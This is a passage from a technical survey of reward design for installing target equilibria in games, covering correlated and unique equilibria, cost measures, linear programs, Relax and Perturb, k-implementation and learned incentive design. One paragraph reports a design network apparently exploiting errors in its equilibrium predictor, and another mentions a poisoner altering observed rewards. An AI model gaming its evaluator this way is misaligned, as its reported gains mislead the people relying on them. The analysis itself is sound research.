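For the two patrols, the largest possible margin is therefore $2c-1$ when $c$ is at least $1/2$. The designer can achieve it by again setting the reward to 1 for different sites and 0 for the same site.

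| Chance of different sites | Gap from the construction | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

So the construction proves that suitable rewards exist, but a designer who wants a wide margin should look for better ones, for example with a linear program. The table also shows that the independent coin tosses fail only narrowly. Two beliefs are exactly equal only in special cases, and a designer can usually make an independent target strict by slightly correlating the players' actions. But a weak correlation creates only a weak incentive. With $c = 0.55$, a patrol that tolerates losses of 0.1 has no reason to follow the dispatcher.

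Such a scheme also requires the designer to reward each patrol according to where both patrols are. If a patrol's reward depended only on its own site, the same site would be best whatever the dispatcher recommended. The dispatcher may need to keep each patrol's recommendation private from the other. At $c = 0.75$, it sends both patrols to the same site a quarter of the time, and a patrol that knew they had both been sent there would rather go to the other site.

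### Deciding before the recommendation arrives

Coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to make strict because a player can deviate only by playing one fixed action throughout instead of following the recommendations. McMahan and colleagues show that it is enough for each player to have one pair of recommended actions that lead to different beliefs about what the others will play. A player that always receives the same recommendation needs no such pair, since the designer can reward that action directly.

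The same rewards work as before. A player that always plays $m$ instead of following its recommendations loses

$$\sum_{\ell} p_{i\ell}\, \lVert \sigma_{i\ell} \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_{i\ell m})$$

No term in this sum is negative, and the term for a recommended action $\ell$ is zero only if the player has the same belief after hearing $\ell$ as after hearing $m$. If two recommended actions lead to different beliefs, the belief after hearing $m$ can equal at most one of them, so the sum is positive.

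McMahan and colleagues prove only this direction in full, but the averaging argument proves the other. If a player hears several recommendations and they all lead to the same belief, they give it no information. Its reward from following them is then an average of what the recommended actions would earn as fixed choices, so at least one of those actions earns at least that average.

An example with three actions per patrol shows that a target can be made a strict coarse correlated equilibrium even when it cannot be made a strict correlated equilibrium. The first patrol can go to A, B or C and the second to X, Y or Z. The dispatcher sends them to (C, Z) half the time. The rest of the time it picks A or B for the first patrol and, independently, X or Y for the second, so each of these four pairs has probability $1/8$. The first patrol thinks X and Y are equally likely whether it hears A or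 B, so the target cannot be a strict correlated equilibrium. But a patrol that hears C knows that its colleague is at Z, and this difference is enough for a strict coarse correlated equilibrium. The construction gives both patrols the following rewards.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first patrol earns about 0.85 on average if it follows the dispatcher, 0.5 if it always goes to C, and 0.35 if it always goes to A or always goes to B, so it strictly prefers to commit to the dispatcher. Once the dispatcher tells it to go to A, however, it would earn exactly as much at B. If the designer cares which of these two sites the patrol visits, the rewards are enough only if the patrol must commit before hearing its instruction.

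The margin depends on how often the dispatcher uses the recommendations that contribute to it, so the sum above includes the weights $p_{i\ell}$. McMahan and colleagues omit these weights when they state the largest $\epsilon$ a designer can guarantee against $\epsilon$-rational players, and their figure can therefore be far too high. If the dispatcher chose (C, Z) only 2 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly among the other four pairs, their formula would give an $\epsilon$ of 1 for rewards between $-1$ and 1, but no rewards in that range could give a margin above 0.04.

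Both kinds of correlated equilibrium require a shared source of randomness, but it need not be a dispatcher. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) notes that in repeated games, no-regret learners can use the history of play as that source.

### Strict or unique

The rewards for the two patrols make the dispatcher's coin toss a strict equilibrium, but they also create other equilibria. Each patrol earns 1 whenever they are apart, so always going to (A, B) is an equilibrium, as is always going to (B, A). The independent coin tosses are also an equilibrium, although each patrol then earns only $1/2$ on average.

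A randomised target can be strict or unique among correlated equilibria, but no choice of rewards can make it both. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which the players act independently, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If the target links the players' actions, it is not a Nash equilibrium, so the game has another correlated equilibrium. If the players randomise independently, the target might be unique, but it cannot be strict. The same holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

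### Unique equilibria in zero-sum games

Wu and colleagues require the target to be the game's only Nash equilibrium. Let $R$ be the matrix of payoffs to the row player in a two-player zero-sum game. The target is a pair of independent mixed strategies $(p, q)$, whose supports (the sets of actions played with positive probability) are $I$ and $J$. They prove that $(p, q)$ is the only Nash equilibrium, with value $v$, if and only if two conditions hold.

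The first condition concerns the players' incentives:

$$(Rq)_i = v \ \text{ for } i \in I, \qquad (Rq)_i < v \ \text{ for } i \notin I$$

$$(p^\top R)_j = v \ \text{ for } j \in J, \qquad (p^\top R)_j > v \ \text{ for } j \notin J$$

A player is indifferent between the actions in its support and does strictly worse with any other action. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, actions outside the support may do just as well as those in it. Suppose the guard in the patrol game can also stay at home and lose a fixed amount whatever the intruder does. If that amount is 1, the guard strictly prefers its usual mixture, which has an expected loss of $2/3$. If that amount is also $2/3$, there is a second equilibrium in which the guard always stays at home and the intruder plays as before.

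The second condition is that the following matrix, made by adding a border to the payoffs on the two supports, is invertible:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The border comes from the equations that $q$ has to satisfy. Every row in $I$ must earn $v$ against $q$, and the probabilities in $q$ must add up to 1. Together these make a linear system with $M$ as its matrix and $q$ and $v$ as its unknowns. If $M$ is invertible, the system has exactly one solution. For the patrol game,

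$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 \\ -2 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 3$$

The determinant is not zero, so $M$ is invertible and the equilibrium is unique.

The proof that the two conditions are sufficient uses a special property of zero-sum games, that players can combine strategies from different equilibria. Suppose $(r,s)$ is a second equilibrium. Then $(r,q)$ and $(p,s)$ are also equilibria with the same value. Any row outside $I$ earns less than $v$ against $q$, so $r$ uses only rows in $I$. Likewise, $s$ uses only columns in $J$. Against $s$, no row can earn more than $v$, or the row player would switch to it. No row in $I$ can earn less either, because $p$ uses all of them and still averages $v$. So $s$ solves the same equations as $q$. Those equations have only one solution, so $s = q$, and a matching argument gives $r = p$.

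Both conditions are also necessary. A result of Goldman and Tucker implies that every zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which all unused actions do strictly worse, so a unique equilibrium must have this property. If $M$ is not invertible, at least one player can shift probability between the actions in its support without changing the payoff of any action in the other player's support. If the shift is small enough, the other player's unused actions remain worse, so the game has a second equilibrium.

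### Which mixtures qualify

An invertible matrix is square, so the two supports must have the same size. This rules out some reasonable-looking targets, such as the guard mixing over A, B and staying at home while the intruder mixes over A and B. The guard's three probabilities must add up to 1 and make the two sites equally attractive to the intruder. That gives only two equations for three probabilities, so the guard can always vary its mixture without giving the intruder a reason to respond.

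Wu and colleagues prove that supports of equal size are also sufficient, as long as the designer's target range for the value of the game includes a number strictly between the payoff limits $-b$ and $b$. A value of exactly $b$ would require every payoff on the supports to be $b$. The column player could then switch to any other action without doing worse, so the equilibrium would not be unique in any game where there is a choice to make.

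They prove sufficiency by writing down a suitable game for every target. They call it extended rock-paper-scissors. Number the $k$ actions in each support from 0 to $k-1$ and count in a circle, so that 0 follows $k-1$. For $k \ge 2$, the payoffs on the supports are

$$R_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{c}{p_i q_j} & \text{if } j \text{ is one place after } i \\[2ex] \dfrac{c}{p_i q_j} & \text{if } j \text{ is two places after } i \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

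Here $c$ is a constant small enough to keep every payoff between $-1$ and 1. If one player plays an action outside its support while the other stays within its own, the first gets $-1$ and the other gets 1. If both play outside their supports, both get 0. For a pure target, where $k = 1$, all other payoffs are also 0, and each player's target action is strictly dominant.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each move loses to the next one in the circle and beats the one after that. The extension divides each payoff by the probability that the two moves meet, so players win or lose less when the pair is common. Suppose the designer wants both players to choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The row player's payoffs are then as follows.

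| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Paper** | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Paper beats rock half the time for $1/2$ and loses to scissors a quarter of the time for 1, so it breaks even. Rock and scissors break even as well. This works for any target, because row $i$ earns

$$-\frac{c}{p_i q_{i+1}}\,q_{i+1} + \frac{c}{p_i q_{i+2}}\,q_{i+2} = 0$$

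against $q$, and the columns cancel in the same way. The first condition therefore holds with value zero, and leaving the support costs a player 1. The second condition holds because the determinant of $M$ is

$$\frac{c^{\,k-1}}{\prod_i p_i q_i}$$

which is always positive. To give the game a value of $v$ instead of zero, the designer multiplies all payoffs by a small positive number and then adds $v$. Neither step changes the equilibrium.

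For the mixtures in the patrol game, the construction gives the rows $(1/2, -1/4)$ and $(-1, 1/2)$, which are the original payoffs with $2/3$ added and the result multiplied by $3/4$. The construction therefore recovers the patrol game in different units. For two patrols that toss independent coins, it gives matching pennies, in which one patrol wins 1 when they meet and the other wins 1 when they don't. A designer can therefore make independent coin tosses the only equilibrium, but in a zero-sum game it has to give the patrols opposing goals.

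### Stage by stage in a Markov game

A Markov-perfect equilibrium must hold at every state and step, so the designer can apply the one-step results to each stage's table of Q values separately. But unlike in the one-step case, players may deviate to reach a better state later.

McMahan and colleagues deal with this by cancelling the future. They start from the last step and work backwards. At each stage they take the rewards $u_i$ that would work in a one-step game, multiply them by the reward bound $B$ or some fraction of it, and subtract what the player can expect afterwards:

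$$r_{i,h}(s,a) = B\,u_i(a) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s')$$

The Q value then reduces to $B\,u_i(a)$. Each $u_i$ must again include the division by length, which McMahan and colleagues omit from the formula in their appendix.

The two-night contest from the first section shows the effect of cancelling. The guard stood at A with probability only $4/7$ on the first night because losing A ended the contest and spared the guard the next night's average loss of $2/3$. The designer can cancel this saving by raising the guard's first-night loss at A from 2 to $8/3$. Every first-night total is then the usual payoff minus $2/3$, so the guard goes back to standing at A with probability $2/3$.

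With $u_i$ between 0 and 1, all future values lie between 0 and $B$, so the rewards stay between $-B$ and $B$ however long the game lasts. The margin at each stage is then the same as in a one-step game. This suggests that McMahan and colleagues don't need to divide their guarantee for $\epsilon$-rational players by the horizon $H$.

They claim only that meeting the one-step condition at every stage is sufficient. The condition also looks necessary, at least for a target that has to be strict at every stage. If a player deviates at one stage and then returns to the target, that stage's table of Q values gives its payoff. If the target fails the one-step test there, no table can make the player worse off for deviating.

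Wu and colleagues prove that rewards can make the target the only Markov-perfect equilibrium of a zero-sum game if and only if two conditions hold. The two players' supports must have the same size at every state and step, including states that play never reaches. The range of acceptable values must also include a number strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$.

Their construction uses a scaled-down extended rock-paper-scissors game at every stage and adds $v^*/H$ to each payoff, which gives a total value of $v^*$. Every state at a given step then has the same value, so no player can gain by steering towards one state instead of another, and the designer has no future incentives to cancel. In the two-night contest with a target value of zero, the second night would have a value of zero for both sides, so the guard would not mind whether the contest ended early.

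McMahan and colleagues' result is broader because it covers any number of players, whose interests may conflict, coincide or both. But it does not establish when a randomised Nash equilibrium can be the only Nash equilibrium in such games. Wu and colleagues answer that question for two-player zero-sum games and leave it open for other games.

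## What the change costs and how the cheapest one is computed

If one set of rewards can install a target, usually many can. A designer who starts from an existing game will want the set that changes the game least, and that set depends on how the designer measures the change.

### One-time and running cost

The one-time cost adds up the size of every change, whether or not anyone ever plays the altered entry. With $r^0$ for the original rewards, it is

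$$C_{\text{one-time}} = \sum_{h,s,a} \lvert r_h(s,a) - r^0_h(s,a) \rvert$$

This measure suits a designer who has to rewrite a published payoff table or a stored data set entry by entry. The running cost weights each change by the probability $\mu_h(s,a)$ that players who follow the target are in state $s$ at step $h$ and choose joint action $a$:

$$C_{\text{running}} = \sum_{h,s,a} \mu_h(s,a)\, \lvert r_h(s,a) - r^0_h(s,a) \rvert$$

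This measure suits a designer who pays the difference every time it comes up. Wu and colleagues call it the forever cost because they assume the players have already found the target and keep playing it. It leaves out whatever the designer pays while the players are still exploring. In a zero-sum game, both measures count each entry once, although changing an entry alters both players' payoffs.

The two measures can rank ways of installing the same target differently. In the two-night contest, raising the guard's first-night loss for an undefended hit on A from 2 to $8/3$ restored the players' usual mixtures, at a one-time cost of $2/3$. Cutting the loss for an undefended hit on B from 1 to $2/3$ also restores them, at a one-time cost of $1/3$. But at the target, the intruder hits an undefended B with probability $4/9$ and an undefended A with probability only $1/9$, so the smaller change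 has the higher running cost, $4/27$ against $2/27$.

### Changing the patrol game

Suppose the designer of the one-night patrol game wants the guard to always stand at A and the intruder to always hit B, and wants either player to lose at least 0.1 by deviating. The intruder already prefers B when the guard is at A, but the guard would gain 1 by moving to B. The designer therefore lowers the guard's payoff for meeting the intruder at B from 0 to −1.1.

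| | Intruder hits A | Intruder hits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0 | −1 |
| **Guard at B** | −2 | −1.1 |

The guard now does better at A than at B, by 2 if the intruder hits A and by 0.1 if the intruder hits B. Standing at A is therefore strictly dominant, and the intruder's only best reply is to hit B, so this is the game's only equilibrium. The one-time cost is 1.1, and the running cost is zero because the guard never stands at B.

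No smaller change would work. Against a hit on B, the guard's payoff at A must go from 1 below its payoff at B to 0.1 above it, a shift of 1.1. The designer could raise the payoff at A by 0.5 and lower the payoff at B by 0.6 for the same one-time cost, but it would then pay 0.5 every night. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a pure target's own payoff alone whenever possible and changing only the payoffs for deviating from it. This is impossible if the target's payoff is already at the limit of the permitted range, because the designer then cannot make one player's deviations any worse.

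Hitting B is not yet dominant for the intruder, who would earn 2 from A and only 1.1 from B if the guard stood at B. Lowering the same entry to −2.1 makes hitting B dominant, at a one-time cost of 2.1 and still no running cost.

Now suppose the designer wants both players to choose each site half the time and the value of the game to stay at $-2/3$. It can set the guard's loss from an undefended hit to $4/3$ at both sites. Each player is then indifferent between the sites when the other chooses each half the time. This changes the two losses by $1/3$ and $2/3$, so the one-time cost is 1. Each outcome occurs a quarter of the time, so the running cost is $1/4$.

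| Target | Changed payoffs | One-time cost | Running cost | Guard's average under the original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A, hit B | One, to −1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, dominant for both | One, to −2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both toss a fair coin | Two, to −4/3 | 1 | 1/4 | −3/4 |

By one-time cost the coin tosses are the cheapest of the three, and by running cost they are the most expensive.

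The last column gives the guard's true losses if a poisoner has altered only the rewards that the guard sees. In the original game, the guard lost $2/3$ on average. With the coin tosses, the rewards it sees still average $-2/3$, but its true average loss is $3/4$. If the designer instead makes real transfers between the players, the guard receives $2/3$ in a quarter of the rounds and pays $1/3$ in another quarter. The net gain of $1/12$ brings its average reward back to $-2/3$. The running cost is larger than this net transfer because it adds the two payments instead of subtracting one from the other.

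Wu and colleagues work through a similar case with two companies that bottle water from the same spring. One of them has a filter that works if one company pollutes but not if both do, and in the only equilibrium each company pollutes half the time. The government can stop the pollution by fining any company that pollutes alone and giving the money to the other, at a one-time cost of just over 2. Fining only the company with the filter is also enough, and costs just over 1. The cheapest change therefore treats the companies unequally, because the cost measure has no term for fairness. Both schemes have a running cost of zero, because neither company pollutes at the target.

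### A linear program for a fixed target

The designer can compute such changes with a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Efficient solvers exist for these problems even when they are very large. For a two-player zero-sum game with target $(p,q)$ and supports $I$ and $J$, the program of Wu and colleagues chooses the payoffs $R$ and the value $v$ to minimise

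$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \lvert R_{ij} - R^0_{ij} \rvert$$

subject to

$$(Rq)_i = v \ \text{ for } i \in I, \qquad (Rq)_i \le v - \iota \ \text{ for } i \notin I$$

$$(p^\top R)_j = v \ \text{ for } j \in J, \qquad (p^\top R)_j \ge v + \iota \ \text{ for } j \notin J$$

$$\underline{v} \le v \le \overline{v}, \qquad \lvert R_{ij} \rvert \le b - \lambda$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are 1 for the one-time cost and $p_i q_j$ for the running cost. To remove the absolute values, the designer replaces each one with a new variable that must be at least $R_{ij} - R^0_{ij}$ and at least $R^0_{ij} - R_{ij}$. Minimising the sum then lowers this variable to the larger of the two.

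The constraints are the incentive conditions for a unique equilibrium, with a margin $\iota$ in place of the strict inequalities. Without the margin, a minimum-cost solution might not exist. In the patrol game, making "guard A, hit B" the unique equilibrium has a cost of $1 + \iota$, so the designer could always lower the cost by shrinking $\iota$, but at $\iota = 0$ the guard would be indifferent. The small number $\lambda$ leaves room inside the payoff limits for a later step.

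The constraints are linear only because the designer has fixed $p$ and $q$. If the designer also had to choose $p$ and $q$, the constraints would contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown payoffs. Choosing the best policy within a budget is NP-hard even with a single agent.

For the coin tosses in the patrol game, the constraints require the two payoffs for a defended hit to be equal, and the two for an undefended hit to be equal. The lowest-cost solutions leave the first pair at 0 and set both payoffs in the second pair to the same number between −2 and −1. Each of these solutions costs 1. Across them, the value of the game ranges from −1 to $-1/2$, so keeping it at $-2/3$ adds no cost. Making the game fair (value zero) would raise the one-time cost to 3.

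McMahan and colleagues write a similar program for any number of players. For a coarse correlated target, the constraint adds a margin $\iota$ to the usual equilibrium condition. Following the recommendations must earn each player at least $\iota$ more than playing any fixed action, except an action that the player is always recommended. If the designer sets $\iota$ higher than the reward limits allow, the program has no solution, even if the target can be made strict with a smaller margin.

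A designer who has no original rewards to stay close to can also use the program. McMahan and colleagues suggest maximising the players' total value, or the value of the worst-off player, so that the players regard the target as fair. Both objectives can be expressed in a linear program.

To extend the program to a Markov game, the designer adds the Q values as variables and imposes the incentive constraints on them at every state and step. Two further sets of equations tie the Q values to the rewards:

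$$Q_{i,h}(s,a) = r_{i,h}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,h+1}(s')$$

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q_{i,h}(s,a), \qquad V_{i,H+1}(s) = 0$$

These are also linear, since the transitions $P$ and the target $\pi$ are known numbers. The weights $\mu$ in the running cost are known too, because they depend only on $P$ and $\pi$.

Solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the program, but the program can become huge. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, which means 10,240 payoffs at every state and step. Each extra player more than doubles that number.

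### Relax and Perturb

The linear program for zero-sum games omits one of the two conditions for a unique equilibrium, that the bordered payoff matrix $M$ be invertible. This condition is not linear, and imposing it directly would make the problem nonconvex and hard to solve.

The omission can matter, as in the fair version of the patrol game with coin tosses, where one of the minimum-cost solutions sets all four payoffs to zero. Every way of playing is then an equilibrium, including tossing coins.

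Wu and colleagues repair this with an algorithm called Relax and Perturb. It solves the linear program and then adds a small random multiple $\varepsilon$ of a game that is known to have the target as its only equilibrium, namely their extended rock-paper-scissors:

$$R = R' + \varepsilon\, R^{\text{eRPS}}, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ uniform on } [-\lambda, \lambda]$$

For the coin tosses, the added game is matching pennies. The all-zero table becomes

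| | Intruder hits A | Intruder hits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | $\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ |
| **Guard at B** | $-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

and for any $\varepsilon$ other than zero, tossing fair coins is the only equilibrium. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the one-time cost is still exactly 3.

The addition leaves the players indifferent within their supports and does not change the value, because in extended rock-paper-scissors every action in the support earns zero against the target. It also makes $M$ invertible with probability 1. With $k$ actions in each support, the determinant of $M$ is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$ of degree $k-1$, and its leading coefficient is the nonzero determinant for extended rock-paper-scissors. The determinant is therefore zero for at most $k-1$ values of $\varepsilon$, and an $\varepsilon$ drawn from a continuous distribution equals one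 of them with probability zero.

The theorem needs a condition that Wu and colleagues do not state. A negative $\varepsilon$ makes the unused actions more attractive by $\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$, which can exceed the margin $\iota$. In the patrol game with "guard A, hit B" as the target, $\varepsilon = -0.3$ would raise the guard's payoff for moving to B from −1.1 to −0.8, and the guard would leave A. The designer can avoid this by keeping $\lambda$ no larger than $\iota$ or drawing only positive values of $\varepsilon$.

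As the margins shrink, the cost of the result approaches the minimum. For the one-time and running costs, the excess over that minimum is at most proportional to the larger of $\iota$ and $\lambda$. In a Markov game, the algorithm solves the larger program and then adds a game scaled by a separate random factor at each state and step. Each added game has a value of zero, so it does not change the incentives at earlier steps.

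Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a few well-known games:

- **Two-finger Morra, simplified.** This two-action game is slightly unfair, with a value of $-1/12$. The algorithm made it fair without changing the equilibrium by altering three payoffs, at a one-time cost of about 0.327. Adding $1/12$ to all four payoffs would have cost 0.333, so here the optimum saves very little.
- **Two-finger Morra, classic.** This version has four actions and infinitely many equilibria. At a cost of 4, the algorithm gave it a single equilibrium in which both players choose all four actions equally often, which ordinary people would find easier to play. But the original game was fair, and the new one has a value of $-1/4$, since the designer had put no constraint on the value.
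- **Rock-paper-scissors-fire-water.** In the equilibrium of this five-action game, players choose fire and water three times as often as each of the other actions. To make all five equally likely, the algorithm tripled the stakes when fire meets water and changed nothing else, at a cost of 4. Switching to a known five-action game with the same equilibrium, rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, would have cost 8. That game does keep every payoff between −1 and 1, however, whereas the cheaper one needs payoffs of 3.

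The algorithm was also timed on random games of up to 512 by 512 actions, or 262,144 payoffs. The slowest case took roughly 10 seconds with a commercial solver on a laptop. The algorithm also produced correct solutions for random Markov games with 10 states, two actions per player and up to 512 steps. In one four-action game, the cost had settled by the time the margins were down to $10^{-4}$, faster than the theorem guarantees. These tests show that the computation is practical when the designer knows the game exactly, but they involved no learning agents.

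### Can the designer work one stage at a time?

A Markov game with many states produces a large optimization problem. Wu and colleagues remark that the designer can split it into smaller ones if the designer does not restrict the value of the game and the cost is a sum over states and steps, as the one-time cost is. The designer would start at the last step, find the cheapest change at each state, and work backwards. A year later, McMahan and colleagues, a group with the same members apart from one, reject this approach. They argue that it can cost more than necessary and can even fail to find a solution that exists, because a designer who has already fixed the later rewards cannot use them to create incentives at earlier steps.

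A small example can test the two claims. On the first night, the guard starts at site X or site Y with equal probability. It earns 1 if it stays there and 0 if it moves to a third site, Z. On the second night, wherever it is, it earns 0 for keeping watch and −1 for sleeping. The game is zero-sum, but the intruder has only one action, so only the guard has a choice. The designer wants the guard to move to Z and keep watch there, with a margin of 0.1.

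A designer who works backwards finds nothing to change on the second night. On the first night, staying is worth 1 more to the guard than moving, so the designer has to shift the payoffs by 1.1 each at X and Y, for a total change of 2.2. A designer who considers both nights together can raise the payoff for keeping watch at Z from 0 to 1.1. Moving is then worth 1.1 from either starting site, and the total change is 1.1. With ten starting sites, the first designer's total would be 11 and the second's would still be 1.1.

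McMahan and colleagues are therefore right. The example meets both conditions in the remark, but the stages still depend on each other even though the total cost is a sum of separate costs, because each stage's Q values include the value of the next. The remark holds if the players' actions don't affect the next state. Future rewards then add the same amount to every entry in a stage's table, so they give no player a reason to deviate. The mistake does not affect Relax and Perturb, which handles all stages in one program.

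To show the other half of the objection, the example needs a third night and a limit on rewards. Suppose all rewards must lie between −1 and 1. On each of the last two nights, keeping watch earns 0.9 if the guard stayed and −0.9 if it moved, while sleeping earns 0 if it stayed and −1 if it moved, so the later stages already satisfy the designer. Staying is then worth 3.6 more than moving in future rewards, and first-night rewards can offset at most 2. The stage-by-stage method would find no solution, although changing the later rewards would be enough.

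In the two-night example, the advantage of the joint solution depends on the cost measure. The bonus at Z has a running cost of 1.1, since the guard collects it in every run. Lowering the payoff for staying at X and Y has no running cost, because the guard never stays.

### Promises that nobody collects

All of these designers can lower payoffs as well as raise them. A designer with no authority over the players may only be able to promise them money on top of what the game already pays. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied this case under the name *k*-implementation, where *k* is the most the designer may have to pay.

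In *Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023), the designer promises payments for particular combinations of strategies and assumes that players avoid every dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. The cost is the largest total payment promised for any combination of undominated strategies.

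As Chen and colleagues recall, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a designer can implement a Nash equilibrium at zero cost. In the stag hunt, the designer can promise 3.1 to a hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts hares, slightly more than the 3 that hunting hares always earns. The stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt it and the designer never has to pay. This works only if the hunters believe the designer would pay.

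A target that is not an equilibrium costs the designer money. For the guard to stay at A while the intruder hits B, the designer has to pay the guard at least the 1 that it would gain by moving. A payment of exactly 1 is enough, since dominance allows ties. The designer also promises the intruder 2 for hitting B when the guard is there, but never has to pay it because the guard stays at A. The total cost is therefore 1 per night. The designer who could lower payoffs had a running cost of zero, because it could punish deviations instead of rewarding compliance.

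### When a whole set of behaviours will do

A designer may only want the players to avoid certain strategies, without minding exactly how they behave otherwise. Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether promises can restrict the players to a given set of strategies, even with two players and a budget of zero.

The proof turns a covering puzzle into a game. The puzzle has $3n$ items and a collection of three-item sets, with each item in exactly three of the sets, and asks whether some $n$ of the sets cover every item exactly once. In the game, each item is an undesired strategy, and each pairing of an item with a set that contains it is a desired one. To eliminate an undesired strategy, the designer has to pick a desired strategy that will dominate it, which amounts to picking a set to cover the item. Because the designer has no budget, the payoffs allow only one pick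 per item, and a set picked for one of its items must be picked for all three. One player tries to match the other's item while the other tries to stay one item ahead, so they cannot settle on a few items and leave the rest uncovered. Promises that eliminate every undesired strategy at no cost therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The difficulty thus comes from choosing which strategy will dominate each undesired one, a choice that a designer with a single pure target does not face. The problem also remains NP-hard for many players with two strategies each, even if each player's payoff depends on only three others. But Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for most cases with few players and few strategies. It corrects a flawed 2011 algorithm by researchers who had themselves found errors in Monderer and Tennenholtz's hardness proof and algorithm. Wu and colleagues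 leave a related problem open for their setting, where the designer cares which actions the players use but not how often.

### Goals about what happens over time

*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) states goals about the whole course of play in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The game goes on forever, each player maximises its long-run average reward, and the designer distributes a limited budget of extra rewards over players and states.

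In one example, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a grid of three squares by two. A robot loses 1 for every move and earns 3 each time it arrives at the corner it is heading for. The shortest trip takes two moves and passes through either the upper or the lower middle square. Both routes give a robot an average of $1/2$ per move, so in some equilibria the robots use the same middle square and keep meeting there. The designer wants them to eventually stop meeting, so it adds 1 to one robot's reward for reaching a corner through the lower middle square, and 1 to the other's for reaching a corner through the upper one. Each robot can now average 1 per move, but only on its own route, so in every equilibrium they eventually stop meeting.

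Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In weak implementation, the reward scheme must produce at least one Nash equilibrium that meets the goal. Strong implementation also requires every other equilibrium to meet the goal, much as Wu and colleagues require a unique equilibrium. For general formulae, both versions are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly taking a very long time. Checking whether a given system satisfies such a formula is also PSPACE-complete.

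The problems become easier if the goal has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those must keep recurring too". For such goals, weak implementation is NP-complete. Strong implementation is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because the designer must also check that the chosen scheme leaves no bad equilibrium.

### Learning to design

A designer may care only about the result, such as high welfare or short queues, and not about which equilibrium produces it. The equilibrium then depends on the rewards the designer is choosing, so the linear program no longer applies. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* uses two neural networks for this case. The first takes a description of the problem and outputs a game. The second, trained beforehand, predicts that game's equilibrium. The designer scores the predicted equilibrium, uses the second network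 to compute how small changes in the payoffs would change the score, and adjusts the first network to improve it.

The method needs a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Nash equilibria are unsuitable because a game can have several separate ones, which may appear or vanish after a small change in payoffs. The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set, as do the coarse correlated equilibria, so the method can always select the one with the highest entropy. It also tolerates equilibria in which a player could gain up to 0.01 by deviating, which makes the selected equilibrium differentiable almost everywhere.

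For each of three tasks, a single design network handled two-player games from 2 by 2 up to 12 by 12 or 16 by 16 actions. In contract design, an employer promises payments to its workers but sees only the outcome, not what each worker did. In the inverse equilibrium task, the network must produce a game whose equilibrium matches a given distribution. In machine scheduling, taxes steer users between machines so that the busiest one finishes sooner. The table compares average scores under the predicted equilibrium with those under the equilibrium a conventional solver computed for the same games.

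| Task and score | Type of equilibrium | Predicted | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Inverse: divergence from the target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
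| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |

The designs still help on average under the solver's equilibria. In the inverse task they do much better than a game whose equilibrium is uniform play, which scores 0.400. But most of the predicted gain disappears in the scheduling task and in contracts with correlated equilibria. The share of those contracts that leave the employer no worse off falls from 79 to 52 per cent. A likely reason is that the design network has learned to exploit errors in the equilibrium predictor. To counter this, *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* suggests training the predictor further on the games that the design network produces.

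Even in the inverse task, the target is only the most random of many approximate equilibria, so the players may settle on another. For a fixed target in a game with known payoffs, a linear program gives a guaranteed margin and a cost close to the minimum. The learned method is more useful when the designer cannot name a target in advance or needs designs for many games quickly. Its computing time grows in proportion to the size of the payoff table, so large numbers of players are as much of an obstacle for it as for the linear program.

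## Shaping an opponent's rewards in attacker-defender games

A player inside a game can also change what its opponent expects to gain. A defender can plant decoys that make part of a network look worth attacking, and an attacker can pretend to want something it doesn't. Unlike an outside designer, such a player receives a payoff from the game itself. Most work on these games assumes that one side moves first.

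### Committing before the other side moves

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses a best response. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower knows the probability of each action but not which one the leader will play.

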